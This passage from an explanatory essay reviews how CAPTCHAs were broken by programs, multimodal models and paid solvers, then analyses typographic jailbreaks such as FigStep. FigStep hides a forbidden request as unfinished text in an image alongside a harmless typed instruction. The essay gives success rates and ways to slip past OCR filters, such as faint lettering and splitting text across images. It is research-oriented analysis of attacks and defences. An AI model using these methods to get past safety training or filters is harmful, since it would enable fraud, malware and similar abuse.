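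The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments. With mild distortion, both were right nearly every time. As the researchers increased the distortion, people's accuracy usually fell sooner than the network's. In one experiment, small ripples ran along the strokes of each character. People read these characters well up to level 40 on the researchers' scale and badly from level 60, while the network still recognised more than 96% of them at level 80.

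The network had been trained on 90,000 examples for each experiment, all in the same font, while the employees had no comparable training. Despite this difference, the comparison is a reasonable test of security, because an attacker can also collect or generate thousands of examples. A website that distorted its letters more heavily would therefore have turned away customers before it stopped a well-trained program.

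### The end of the segmentation defence

Designers responded by making letters harder to separate, usually by drawing lines through them or squeezing them together. In 2011, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tested their program, Decaptcha, on 15 popular CAPTCHAs and broke 13 of them by their 1% standard. The table gives results for the five on which they also compared Decaptcha with people. Decaptcha could skip difficult pictures, so its score is the share of attempted pictures that it solved. The human figures are estimates for paid workers.

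| CAPTCHA | Main defence against segmentation | Decaptcha | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | Complex background | 70% | 89–95% |
| Authorize | Noise and similar colours | 66% | 95–98% |
| eBay | Touching characters | 43% | 93% |
| Baidu | Touching characters and lines | 5% | 90–93% |
| reCAPTCHA | Touching characters | 0% | 72–75% |

Decaptcha often got around a defence without solving the segmentation problem. It couldn't detect where one of eBay's digits ended and the next began, but there were always six digits of about the same width, so it could estimate where to cut. The technology site Slashdot used real words, so a spellchecker raised the researchers' success rate from 24% to 35%. Only reCAPTCHA and Google's own CAPTCHA resisted completely. Google varied the number and size of its characters, so Decaptcha had no regular pattern to exploit.

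Other defences reduced people's accuracy more than programs'. When a CAPTCHA used capital and small letters as well as digits, human accuracy fell from 98% to 82%, while a program's fell only from 100% to 92%.

Each of these attacks still depended on a hand-written segmentation routine, so a designer could force the attacker to start again by changing the test. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014), in *The End is Nigh*, avoided this by segmenting and recognising the letters together.

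A "c" pressed against an "l" can look like a "d". A program that separates the letters before reading them has to treat this shape as one letter or two before it has tried to read either. The new program marks every plausible cut and scores each resulting piece by how closely it resembles a known character. It then takes a vote among the possible sequences of pieces, giving more weight to those that contain convincing characters. It can therefore read the shape as "cl" instead of "d" if that leaves more recognizable letters on either side.

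Trying so many combinations was slow, and an early version could take nine hours on a 12-letter picture. The researchers sped it up by discarding unlikely cuts and considering two letters at a time, which cut the average to about six seconds on a laptop. People took about 2.6 seconds to get started and another second for each character, so a six-letter test took them eight to nine seconds.

With the same settings, the program solved 51% of eBay's CAPTCHAs, 28% of Wikipedia's and 5% of Yahoo's. It solved about 22% of reCAPTCHA's according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives 33%. Baidu's switch to hollow letters after 2011 seems to have backfired, because the program solved 55% of the new CAPTCHAs and 39% of the old ones.

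Bursztein and colleagues also tested whether squeezing letters closer together could save the defence. They paid people to solve 16,000 six-letter CAPTCHAs at eight different spacings and ran their program on the same spacings. When the letters were close enough together to bring the program's success rate close to zero, people solved fewer than 20% of the CAPTCHAs. They now warn on their web page for the 2011 study that its design advice is obsolete.

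*A simple generic attack on text captchas* describes another attack, which broke designs from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others. Its success rates ranged from 5% to 77%, and it took less than 15 seconds per picture on an ordinary desktop computer.

Deep neural networks, which Facebook's Rosetta also used, then removed much of the work still done by hand. Google had built such a network by 2013 to read house numbers in street photographs. Bursztein and colleagues reported that deep networks far outperformed their own program on some reCAPTCHA pictures and might read them much better than people could. In *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) cite 2014 accuracy figures of over 99% for machines and 33% for people. The human figure presumably comes from unusually distorted text, since people did much better in most other studies.

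In 2017, the AI company Vicarious showed that a program could solve CAPTCHAs with far less training. Its model also handled segmentation and recognition together. Inside Science reported that it solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's pictures, compared with 87.4% for people. On a separate test of text in photographs, it beat deep networks while using training data 300 times as efficiently, according to *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Vicarious co-founder Dileep George argued in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) that designers could have blocked earlier attacks with small changes. That was true of most attacks on single systems, but less so of the 2014 program, which worked on eight designs without adjustment.

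People were still more accurate than the Vicarious program, but that didn't help websites much, because a program that passes two thirds of the time needs only one or two attempts.

### Paying people to pass

An attacker can also hire people to solve CAPTCHAs. The test then correctly detects that a person is answering, but it still lets in the attacker, whom the website's owners wanted to keep out.

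Commercial services sell these solutions in bulk. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, cite earlier measurements of first-attempt accuracy of 80–90%, solving times of a few seconds to tens of seconds, and prices of roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents per CAPTCHA. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues said hiring low-paid workers cost less than reproducing their program. The success rates of automated solvers may therefore have mattered less to spammers at the time than to researchers.

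Distorting the text more effectively can't solve this problem, because an attacker whose program can't read the letters can pay a person h to read them. A CAPTCHA therefore stops only attackers for whom an account is worth less than h.

Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues had already described CAPTCHAs as a way for websites to raise spammers' costs, and suggested using them more than once per spammer. An email provider could require another CAPTCHA after a certain number of messages, and use its spam filter to decide how often.

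Suppose the spammer in the earlier example had sent the 25 million pictures from free email accounts, 1,000 from each. At one cent per solution, opening the 25,000 accounts would have cost $250, a small part of the $4,500 profit. If the provider had required a solution for every 100 messages, the cost would have been $2,500. Most ordinary users would rarely have noticed this requirement, because few send hundreds of emails in a short time.

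### Picture puzzles, behaviour and reputation

As programs became better at reading, designers first looked for other things that people could recognise more easily than programs could. A CAPTCHA called Asirra asked visitors to tell cats from dogs, but within a year researchers broke it with a classifier that examined the pictures' texture. MintEye asked people to undistort an image, and an attacker defeated it with 23 lines of code. NuCaptcha put its text in a video, and two teams broke it in different ways.

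Google's reCAPTCHA began showing visitors grids of photographs and asking them to select every square that contained, for example, a traffic light. Zhang and Zhou cite a study in which a standard object-detection program solved these puzzles almost 100% of the time. Because the grid already divides the picture into squares, much of the remaining task is recognition, a weakness Chellapilla and Simard would have noticed.

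Websites can also examine how a visitor solves a puzzle. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a slider test that records the movement at ten points, then checks whether the path, speed and duration look human. Bursztein and colleagues pointed out that timing alone is weak evidence, because a program can wait before it answers. Programs can also imitate more complicated behaviour. Zhang and Zhou mention software that simulates a person's mouse movements, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite programs that learned by trial and error to pass behavioural tests.

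A third kind of evidence comes from the visitor's connection and history. Bursztein and colleagues suggested that websites use information such as IP address and location to give trusted visitors an easier test and suspicious ones a harder one. Later in 2014, Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that let many visitors pass by ticking a box. Websites can also check the browser or device for signs that a program is controlling it.

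SpamAssassin similarly combines weak evidence from many sources. An attacker who can read the text still has to get past the other checks. Combining evidence may also help against paid solvers, since thousands of solutions from one address look suspicious even if people typed them all. The puzzle can also be easier if it is only part of the evidence. In *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues designed two new text CAPTCHAs for Google to be as usable as possible, after an evaluation with more than 27,000 respondents.

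The approach also has drawbacks. Websites have to collect information about their visitors, and people with unusual browsers or shared connections may face harder tests. Bursztein and colleagues thought that only large providers would know enough about normal traffic to judge reputation well. That favours Google, whose reCAPTCHA is used on about 90% of the 11.3 million websites in Zhang and Zhou's figures.

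Reputation checks also lack the openness of the original CAPTCHA, because a reputation score works better if attackers don't know how the website calculates it. Someone who gets past the check by renting a more trustworthy internet connection has not solved a useful AI problem.

### Multimodal models as solvers

The programs described so far had to be built or trained to solve CAPTCHAs, but a vision-language model can answer one from a screenshot and the website's instruction, without special preparation.

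Distorted words are now among the easiest tests for such models. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) left distorted text out of its benchmark because even simple models could solve it. Wu and colleagues included distorted text when they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 20 kinds of CAPTCHA and compared the model with people.

| Task | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
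| Read a distorted word | 98.5% | 84% |
| Select the vowels | 97.5% | 80.5% |
| Match a colour | 99% | 88.5% |
| Read a classic character CAPTCHA | 32% | 92% |
| Slide a block into place | 36% | 74% |
| Select characters using arithmetic | 2.5% | 78% |
| Swap pieces of a jigsaw | 1.5% | 80.5% |

The model did better than people on seven of the 20 tasks. Training greatly improved its reading of distorted words, as it had solved only about 2% of them beforehand. The larger models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92% within two attempts without that training.

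One model read 98.5% of distorted words but only 32% of classic character CAPTCHAs. Zhang and Zhou found a smaller gap in 11 older models, which on average read 84% of words but only 57% of strings that mixed letters and digits. The strings were case-sensitive, and models confused characters such as "1", "l" and "I". A model may be able to correct a misread letter in a word from the letters around it, but not in a random string. People also did worse on the strings, reading 87% of them and almost 100% of words.

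Wang, Zhu and colleagues concentrated on newer kinds of puzzle. They tested seven models, or versions of models, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. With carefully worded instructions, the models were right 43% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5, 61% of the time.

Success rates differed sharply between types. The models' average success rate was above 40% on 11 types, including choosing the right animal and following a path, close to 40% on one more, and below 20% on the remaining six. A 40% success rate would be a problem for a website that allows three attempts, because a model would pass at least once 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

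Most of these six required an exact position, a correct order or a count. GPT-5 could often describe the solution but not carry it out. In one puzzle, it explained how to follow a car's path to the end, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the target. In another, it gave the total of the dice as 92 when it was 69.

The researchers used this weakness to redesign the animal puzzle. The visitor now had to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes, instead of just selecting the animal. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 23% of the time. The researchers argued that people would still find the puzzle natural, but they listed no human success rate alongside the models' rates. Clicking a small eye accurately could be hard for someone with a tremor or poor eyesight.

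The format of a test can also change the result. Zhang and Zhou's models scored 50% on average on a dice puzzle, while GPT-5 scored zero on the one in COGNITION. But in Zhang and Zhou's example, the models only have to decide whether the dice match a given number, so guessing should be right about half the time. Better prompting raised their models' average on sliders from 11% to 80%, but the models only had to describe where the slider should go, not move it.

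Luo and colleagues tested models as agents that had to click and drag in a real browser. The best, which used OpenAI's o3, passed 40% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. Each agent was given each of the 20 puzzle types only once, so these percentages are based on few puzzles.

The newest models in these four studies, the versions of GPT-5.1, date from November 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, and some puzzles that were hard in 2025 may no longer be hard. One of the six hard types in COGNITION already looked vulnerable, because GPT-5's success rate on it rose from zero to 50% after the model was given two solved examples.

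Leading models still struggle to read some kinds of text, such as the words blended into the shapes of pictures that Peng and colleagues tested in 2026. In Zhang and Zhou's tests, older models on average solved fewer than 1% of puzzles with letters hidden in visual illusions. A website could build a CAPTCHA from such pictures, but it might not work for long. Peng and colleagues trained a small model to near-human accuracy, and if a CAPTCHA generates endless pictures, attackers can train on them.

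Models also have to compete with paid human solvers on price. For the CAPTCHA types that models could solve reliably in 2025, Wang, Zhu and colleagues put GPT-5's cost at less than 10 cents per success, which could still be several times what a person charges. For simple reading, machines are now cheaper. At the prices given earlier for reading documents, GPT-6 Luna can transcribe a whole page for a tenth of a cent, a fifth of the lowest human price for a single CAPTCHA. Some commercial services combine models with human workers, presumably leaving people the puzzles that are difficult for models.

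### When a model can read the test but declines

A model that can read a CAPTCHA may still not answer, because developers can train it to decline such requests. The website then relies on the model's refusal, since the distorted letters no longer keep the program out. Pass rates can hide this change because a refusal lowers them just as a misreading does, even though the model might have answered correctly if asked differently.

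Distorted words once hindered every program, whatever its maker intended. Refusal protects websites less evenly because it depends on developers choosing to train their models to refuse, which websites can't control. An attacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse, or train an open one to solve CAPTCHAs, as Wu and colleagues did for their research.

Developers also have reasons not to make the refusal too strict. Transcribing a distorted word is much like transcribing a damaged scan, which is an ordinary request. A blind person may need help with a visual test that would otherwise shut them out. Companies also want agents that can book tickets or fill in forms for their customers, and Luo and colleagues argue that such agents will have to solve CAPTCHAs to be useful on many commercial websites. These agents work for legitimate customers, so a test that only separates people from programs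 would wrongly exclude them.

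## Jailbreaking multimodal AI with text inside images

Developers also train models to refuse requests that could lead to far more harm than solving a CAPTCHA, such as requests for help with fraud or malicious software. In a typographic jailbreak, the user gets round the refusal by putting the request in an image, often with a harmless typed instruction alongside it.

Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak by comparing two probabilities. Let Q be a forbidden request as someone would ordinarily type it, and J(Q) the same request after the attacker has changed its form. The change is a jailbreak if

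Pr[the reply to J(Q) fulfils Q] > Pr[the reply to Q fulfils Q].

The comparison with typed requests is necessary because models sometimes comply with forbidden requests even when they are typed. If a model helps with 50% of forbidden requests when they are typed and 40% when the same requests are in pictures, its safety training has a serious weakness, but putting the requests in pictures has not made the model more likely to comply.

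### Who attacks and who suffers

In a typographic jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The harm usually falls on other people, such as victims of a fraud that the model helped plan, but users can also harm themselves, for example by pressing a model for medical advice it isn't fit to give.

Researchers use similar names for several other attacks that involve pictures. In one, a written label makes a model misidentify an object. If someone sticks a note with the word "bread" on an apple, an image classifier may identify the apple as bread. Anyone who can place the label can carry out the attack, and it harms those who rely on the classifier, such as a shop whose self-checkout charges the wrong price. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites a benchmark on which misleading text lowered models' performance by up to 42%. The label contains no request for the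 model to refuse.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions where a model will find them while working for someone else. For example, an attacker might use a picture on a web page to make an AI agent forward its user's emails. Gong and colleagues call the relationship between the planted text and the user's instruction a "power struggle". In a typographic jailbreak, the same person writes both the typed instruction and the text in the picture, so the two work together. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe their tests as prompt injection, but they measured whether models would comply with harmful requests in pictures, which is jailbreaking by the definitions used here.

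An attacker can also compute pixel noise, small changes to an image that push a model towards a chosen output but mean nothing to a person. A user or a third party can do this, so the victims may be the same as in a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Computing the noise often requires access to the model's internal workings, while a typographic jailbreak requires only the access that any customer has.

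### The FigStep experiment

FigStep (2023) was the first systematic study of typographic jailbreaks, and later versions of the paper added newer models. Gong and colleagues chose ten topics restricted by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each, and checked by hand that all 500 violated the policies. They then reworded each question as the start of an unfinished text, put it in a picture, and gave the model the picture with a typed instruction, harmless in itself, to complete the text.

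The researchers tested six open models, each built on an existing language model. They asked each question five times and counted a success if any reply gave a forbidden answer. They judged the replies by hand because they considered automatic judges unreliable.

| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
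| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2 had the strictest safety training for text, but FigStep raised the share of questions it answered from 23.8% to 82.6%. The increase was largest on the seven of ten topics where the text training had worked best, from 5.1% to 76.9%. On the other three topics, which called for expert advice, the model had already answered 67.3% of the typed questions.

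The version with the 13B Vicuna model answered most of the typed questions, so there was little safety training for FigStep to get around.

CogVLM's 8.2% is misleading for a different reason. The model handled typed questions badly when there was no picture, often replying that the image contained no such information. This problem, rather than caution, explains much of the low figure. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for FigStep, a difference of about 30 percentage points instead of 38.

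Allowing repeated tries and using human judges raised the success rates compared with many later studies. In a smaller test of 50 questions, a single try succeeded on 82% of them with LLaVA and at most about 60% with the other two models. Five tries raised the rates to 92%, 90% and 82%. On the same test, human judges found success rates 18 to 20 percentage points higher than an AI judge did.

### Which part of the attack did the work

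Gong and colleagues used the same 50 questions to test which parts of FigStep mattered. They gave three of the models different combinations of its words, picture and typed instruction.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's picture without the typed instruction | 4% | 34% | 0% |
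| The bare question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The second and last rows contain the same words, but moving the forbidden ones into a picture raised the success rate by 32 percentage points on LLaVA, 60 on MiniGPT-4 and 82 on CogVLM.

However, images containing only the question mostly failed. On LLaVA they succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 32% for the typed question. This suggests that a gap in safety training for images doesn't fully explain why other image prompts worked.

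Combining FigStep's wording with text in an image worked much better than either did alone. On LLaVA, FigStep's wording raised the success rate by 28 percentage points when everything was typed, and putting the bare question in an image lowered it by 32. If these effects simply added up, the combination would have succeeded 28% of the time, but FigStep succeeded 92% of the time. For MiniGPT-4, the same sum gives 38%, but the actual rate was 90%.

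Gong and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. A model completing an unfinished text may be less likely to refuse than one answering a question. They suggest that without the typed instruction, the model fails to interpret the user's request. The table can't fully separate these explanations because it counts refusals, misunderstandings and irrelevant replies as failures. With only 50 questions, each one changes the result by two percentage points, but the gains from the full attack are far too large for that to matter.

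### Why safety training on text may not cover pictures

A language model such as Llama 2 learns from typed examples to refuse harmful requests. When developers attach an image encoder, they train the combined system to understand pictures, but they may not train it to refuse harmful requests that the pictures contain. Gong and colleagues argue that this was the weakness in the models they tested, which could understand words in a picture but had not learned to apply the same limits to them.

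As evidence, the researchers compared the models' internal representations of forbidden questions with those of harmless questions on the same topics. In two-dimensional plots for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed forbidden and harmless questions formed separate groups, as they should if a model distinguishes harmful from harmless. With FigStep, the two groups overlapped.

CogVLM doesn't fit this account as well. Its harmful and harmless questions overlapped in every format, including plain text, so the plot doesn't show why the picture made such a difference. The researchers suspected the cause was the model's unusually close connection between its text and image components. A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences that the model can use.

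Newer models seem to carry over more of what they learned from text to images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the requests when they were typed and 87.5% when the harmful words were in a picture and the typed instruction was neutral. GLM-4.1V had the largest drop, from 79.2% to 61.7%, while Gemma 4 refused slightly more often with the picture. A model that failed to refuse may still have given a useless answer.

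The average refusal rate was only 65.3% when a picture of a harmful activity replaced the words and the neutral instruction stayed the same. All ten models refused the written words more often than the pictures. Li and colleagues concluded that reading the text partly reactivates the safety mechanism a model learned from typed requests.

They also looked for that mechanism inside the models by searching each one for neurons, the small units of a neural network, whose activity made a refusal more likely. They found 88 per model on average, less than 0.01% of the total. When they set these neurons to their level during safe requests, the models refused typed requests similar to those used in the search 9 to 33 percentage points less often. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect. Refusal therefore seems to depend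 mainly on a mechanism that developed for text, which written words in a picture can activate more easily than a photograph can.

Even a blank image can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white rectangle to typed requests and compared the results with text alone. They tested 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky on 17 open models, some with extended reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image made models stricter in 10 settings and looser in 7, with no clear effect in the other 5.

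To find out what had changed, they used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a higher c means it refuses less often overall.

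One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones when given text alone. With a blank image added, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before (d′ went from 1.11 to 1.12), but its threshold for refusing was higher (c rose from 0.25 to 1.10).

This complicates the explanation of FigStep, because the experiment had no version with typed words and a blank picture. Attaching any picture could have caused some of the effect, but probably not all of it, since putting the bare question in a picture mostly failed.

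Zhang and colleagues also dispute a conclusion by Li and colleagues that a model's refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Their results conflict less than this suggests, because Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests. Most of their models refused more than 90% of these from text alone, so adding a picture could not make the models much stricter. Zhang and colleagues included borderline harmless requests, which make a change in strictness easier to detect. The wording of a request may well matter most, even if attaching a picture often changes how strictly a model treats it.

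### Reading the words and judging them

Gong and colleagues also tested the defense used by spam filters, which is to extract the text with OCR and check it. EasyOCR, a free program, read 89% of the text. They then asked Llama 2 whether the extracted text was harmful, and it flagged only 40%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%.

Most of the failures were therefore in judging the text. If OCR read 89% of the pictures and Llama 2 flagged 40% of those, the check would catch about 36% of the requests (0.89 × 0.40). Perfect OCR would raise this only to 40%, while perfect classification would raise it to 89%. Spammers had distorted their words so that OCR couldn't read them, whereas in FigStep the software could usually read the words but didn't classify them as harmful.

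One likely reason is that the extracted text was only part of the request. A short phrase about a dangerous subject could be a news headline, and becomes a request for help only when someone adds an instruction to complete it. That instruction is in the typed text, which looks harmless by itself, so checking the picture and the typed text separately can miss the request.

The choice of questions may also have made the judges look worse. Three of the ten topics concerned expert advice, and a tool built to detect hate or violence may not classify such questions as harmful. The researchers didn't report how often the check would have flagged harmless pictures, so we can't tell how much stricter the judges could have been without blocking ordinary users.

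The vision-language models had the same problem when they did the judging themselves. When the researchers told them in advance to look for harmful instructions in the picture and not to help with them, FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

OpenAI used an OCR check in GPT-4V, an early commercial model that accepted pictures. FigStep succeeded on 34% of the 50 questions with this model, compared with 18% when the questions were typed. On the later GPT-4o, the rates were 48% with FigStep and 28% with typed questions. Splitting the words over several pictures, as image spammers had done, raised FigStep's success rate to 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

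### How newer models respond

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep on six newer models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Three AI models judged each reply, and only clear, usable help counted as a success.

| Model | One try | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 10.1% |
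| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% | 49.1% |

The average for five tries is 21.7%, compared with 82.5% in the original experiment. The newer study used different questions and stricter judging, but human and AI judges differed by only about 20 percentage points in 2023, so judging alone probably doesn't explain the 61-point drop.

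Azulay and colleagues didn't report how often the models answered the same requests in plain text, but an attack that succeeds 10.1% of the time can be at most 10.1 percentage points better than typing the request. On the first four models in the table, FigStep's advantage was therefore at most 4 to 11 points, depending on the model, far below the average of 38 in the original study. It could still have been large on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B.

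A model that resists FigStep can still be vulnerable to other kinds of image text. The same study tried another typographic method, from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. On Qwen3-VL-32B, this method succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for FigStep, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for FigStep. Azulay and colleagues also developed attacks that convey a request through pictures in other ways. One succeeded 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, but a plain-text version succeeded 89.3% of the time, so the model's weakness was mostly not specific to images.

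Two other studies compared typed requests with the same requests in pictures. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The picture column in the table gives the best result from twelve text sizes.

| Model | Typed | In a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

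The prompts worked less well in pictures than in plain text on GPT-4o and Claude, somewhat less well on Mistral, and about equally well on Qwen. Putting them in pictures was therefore not a jailbreak by the definition at the start of this section.

These success rates are high partly because the researchers turned off the safeguards around the three commercial models, and because every prompt already contained a jailbreak technique designed for text. Some techniques depended on strings of characters computed to mislead a text model. On GPT-4o, prompts with these strings succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% of the time in a picture, so turning them into pictures may have destroyed whatever made them work. But the more conventional jailbreak prompts also succeeded less often in pictures, falling from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21% on Claude.

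Pictures were also less effective when their text was hard to read. Heavy blur reduced the success rate on Claude from 18% to 0.7%. Some attacks in such tests may therefore fail because the model can't read the text, and a model that reads better could be easier to attack.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of accompanying picture, then presented each combination with the instruction either typed or written in an image. With 16 models, this produced 261,120 replies. They calculated a second success rate that left out replies in which the model had misunderstood the request:

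conditional success rate = successes / (all replies − misunderstandings).

Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, and instructions written in images succeeded 40.6% of the time. The models misunderstood 0.4% of the typed instructions and 4.1% of those in images. Excluding the misunderstood instructions, the success rates were 50.9% and 42.3%, so misunderstanding accounted for only about 1.6 of the 10 percentage points between them.

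The framing of the request mattered more than whether it was typed. The most effective framing beat the least effective by more than 40 percentage points, which fits the earlier finding that FigStep depended heavily on presenting the request as something to complete. The meaning of the accompanying picture also mattered. An image of an authorisation document raised the success rate by 13 points over no image, while a blank image raised it by only 2. That average could hide larger effects in opposite directions, like those Zhang and colleagues found in individual models.

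The results of Balakrishnan and colleagues are only weak evidence that the advantage of pictures has disappeared, because their pictures left out FigStep's unfinished text. Bare questions in pictures had already done worse than typed ones on two of the three models in the FigStep ablation. MMJailBench is a fairer comparison because one of its framings asked the model to complete a structure, and every framing appeared both as typed text and in a picture. Moving the instruction into a picture lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points on average in MMJailBench, whereas moving the forbidden part of the same words into a picture had raised it by 32 to 82 points in 2023.

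Models varied widely around the average. Success rates for typed and pictured instructions differed by 34 to 51 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, but by only 3.6 points on GPT-5 and 0.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues report the size of each difference but not its direction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also the hardest to attack overall, with success rates of 2.2% and 9%. GLM-4.6V was the easiest, giving harmful help 78.4% of the time.

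Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests with forbidden combinations of text and images in four categories: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The three GPT-5.6 models avoided unsafe output 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, about as often as their predecessors back to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests.

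These scores don't show whether text in an image is more dangerous than typed text. The image tests don't isolate requests written in pictures, and neither card tests the same requests as typed text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.9% for self-harm on the image test and 94.5% on another test in the same card, but OpenAI filled the second test with conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The image tests also leave out fraud and malicious software, although models in MMJailBench were more likely to help with cyber abuse and economic harm than with most other categories.

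Open models remain much easier to attack this way. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with pictures, some containing text. The rates range from 18% for Google's Gemma 4 12B to 52.1% for EuroVLM-9B, with 38% and 28.5% for the two Apertus models.

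## Does the comparison with spam and CAPTCHAs hold?

Typographic jailbreaks resemble image spam closely enough to suggest a forecast. Image spam flourished while filters couldn't cope with pictures and nearly disappeared once they could, so jailbreaks that use text in images may do the same. The argument has three premises:

1. In each case, the gatekeeper reads images worse than the intended reader does.
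2. Senders exploit this difference while it is cheap to do so.
3. Machine reading improves until the difference is gone.

The conclusion is that typographic jailbreaks will fade as image spam did.

| | Image spam | Text CAPTCHA | Typographic jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Spammer | Website | User |
| Gatekeeper | Spam filter | The website's test | A separate filter, the model's safety training, or both |
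| Intended reader | Recipient | Human visitor | AI model |
| What obfuscation costs the sender | Fewer people read or trust the advertisement | More visitors fail and leave | The model may misread the request |
| Successes needed | Thousands of readers | For an attacker, often thousands of accounts | One useful answer |
| Cost of a false positive | Someone loses a legitimate email | A person can't get in | A user doesn't get help with a harmless request |

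CAPTCHAs don't fit the argument well. The website generates the distorted text, so it already knows the answer. CAPTCHAs protect the website because the attacker's program reads that text badly. When programs learned to read distorted text, websites lost this protection. CAPTCHAs are therefore good evidence that machine reading improves, but only image spam suggests that attackers lose when it does.

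### When the model is its own gatekeeper

An AI model without a separate filter has to judge a request as well as answer it, so it is both the filter and the intended reader. A model that has read the words in a picture well enough to give a useful answer has also read them well enough to refuse. A successful jailbreak therefore suggests a weakness in judgement, which better reading won't necessarily fix.

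Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, measured understanding and refusal separately. They took pictures from a collection of harmful requests, altered them to different degrees, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the harmful question typed alongside. With the mildest alteration, the share of requests that the model labelled as harmful when asked to judge them barely changed, from 38.8% to 37.6%, but its refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 73.5%. GPT-5 became better at labelling the requests, yet its refusal rate also fell, from 97.7% to 91.1%.

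The researchers suggest that models learn to interpret pictures from a huge variety of examples, while their safety training covers a much narrower range. A model may then still understand a slightly unusual picture but no longer refuse. They present this as an interpretation that fits their results, and they haven't shown that it is the cause. The harmful question was typed, so the experiment can't show how the models would treat the same words in a picture.

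Many AI products have a separate filter, such as an OCR check. If the model can read text that the OCR program can't, the product has the same weakness that spam filters had in 2006.

The FigStep study offers some evidence of this. Gong and colleagues made the lettering in their pictures much fainter, which should hinder OCR more than it hinders a capable model. On GPT-4V, which had an OCR check, the attack's success rate rose from 34% to 52%. On three open models with no such check, it fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Faint lettering seems to have helped only where there was a separate filter to get past. The tests used just 50 questions, and outsiders couldn't observe what OpenAI's filter had read, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

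A provider could close this gap by filtering with the same model or one that reads equally well. That would cost more than simple OCR, and the filter would still have to judge the text, which was harder than reading it in the original FigStep tests. The premise about reading therefore applies to products whose filter reads less well than the model, and it explains only part of their vulnerability.

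### One answer is enough

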